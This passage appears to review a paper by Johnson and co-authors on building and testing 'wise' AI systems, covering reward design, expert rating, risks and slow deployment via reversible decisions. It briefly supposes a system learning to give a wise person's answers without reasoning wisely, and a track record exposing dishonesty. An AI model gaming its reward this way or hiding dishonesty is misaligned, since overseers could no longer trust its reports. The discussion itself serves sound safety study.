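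It is also hard to train a system to be wise and to test whether it is. Developers usually reward a system's answers, so it might learn to give the answers of a wise person without reasoning wisely. Johnson and his co-authors suggest rewarding it only when both its strategy and its answer are good. To test the system, they would give it new social dilemmas and have its reasoning rated by human experts, or by other AI systems whose scores agree with the experts'. The system would then inherit the raters' idea of wisdom. This may be harmless for intellectual humility, but for DiGiovanni's wisdom concepts it is uncertain whether the raters have the right attitudes.

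They also ask whether wise AI systems could be dangerous. They first answer that people who reason wisely tend to care more about the common good, so perhaps AI systems would too. This inference is weak, because people who reason well about others usually also have human sympathies and reputations to protect. They add that developing wise AI would be riskier than halting AI progress altogether, but seems clearly better than making AI systems more capable without making them wiser. This is a good reason to work on wisdom if development continues anyway, but not a reason to let the resulting systems make irreversible decisions. They expect AI to support human judgement rather than replace it in the medium term, so their case for wise AI doesn't depend on handing such decisions over to it.

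Johnson and his co-authors accept that tests can't fully establish an AI system's wisdom in advance, and recommend integrating such systems into the world slowly. People could let a successor make many reversible decisions before trusting it with an irreversible one. Its record would reveal carelessness, dishonesty and some kinds of overconfidence. The record would be much weaker evidence of whether the successor was right to use a single probability, or to judge a charter by its worst case, because decisions made by different standards can all turn out well.
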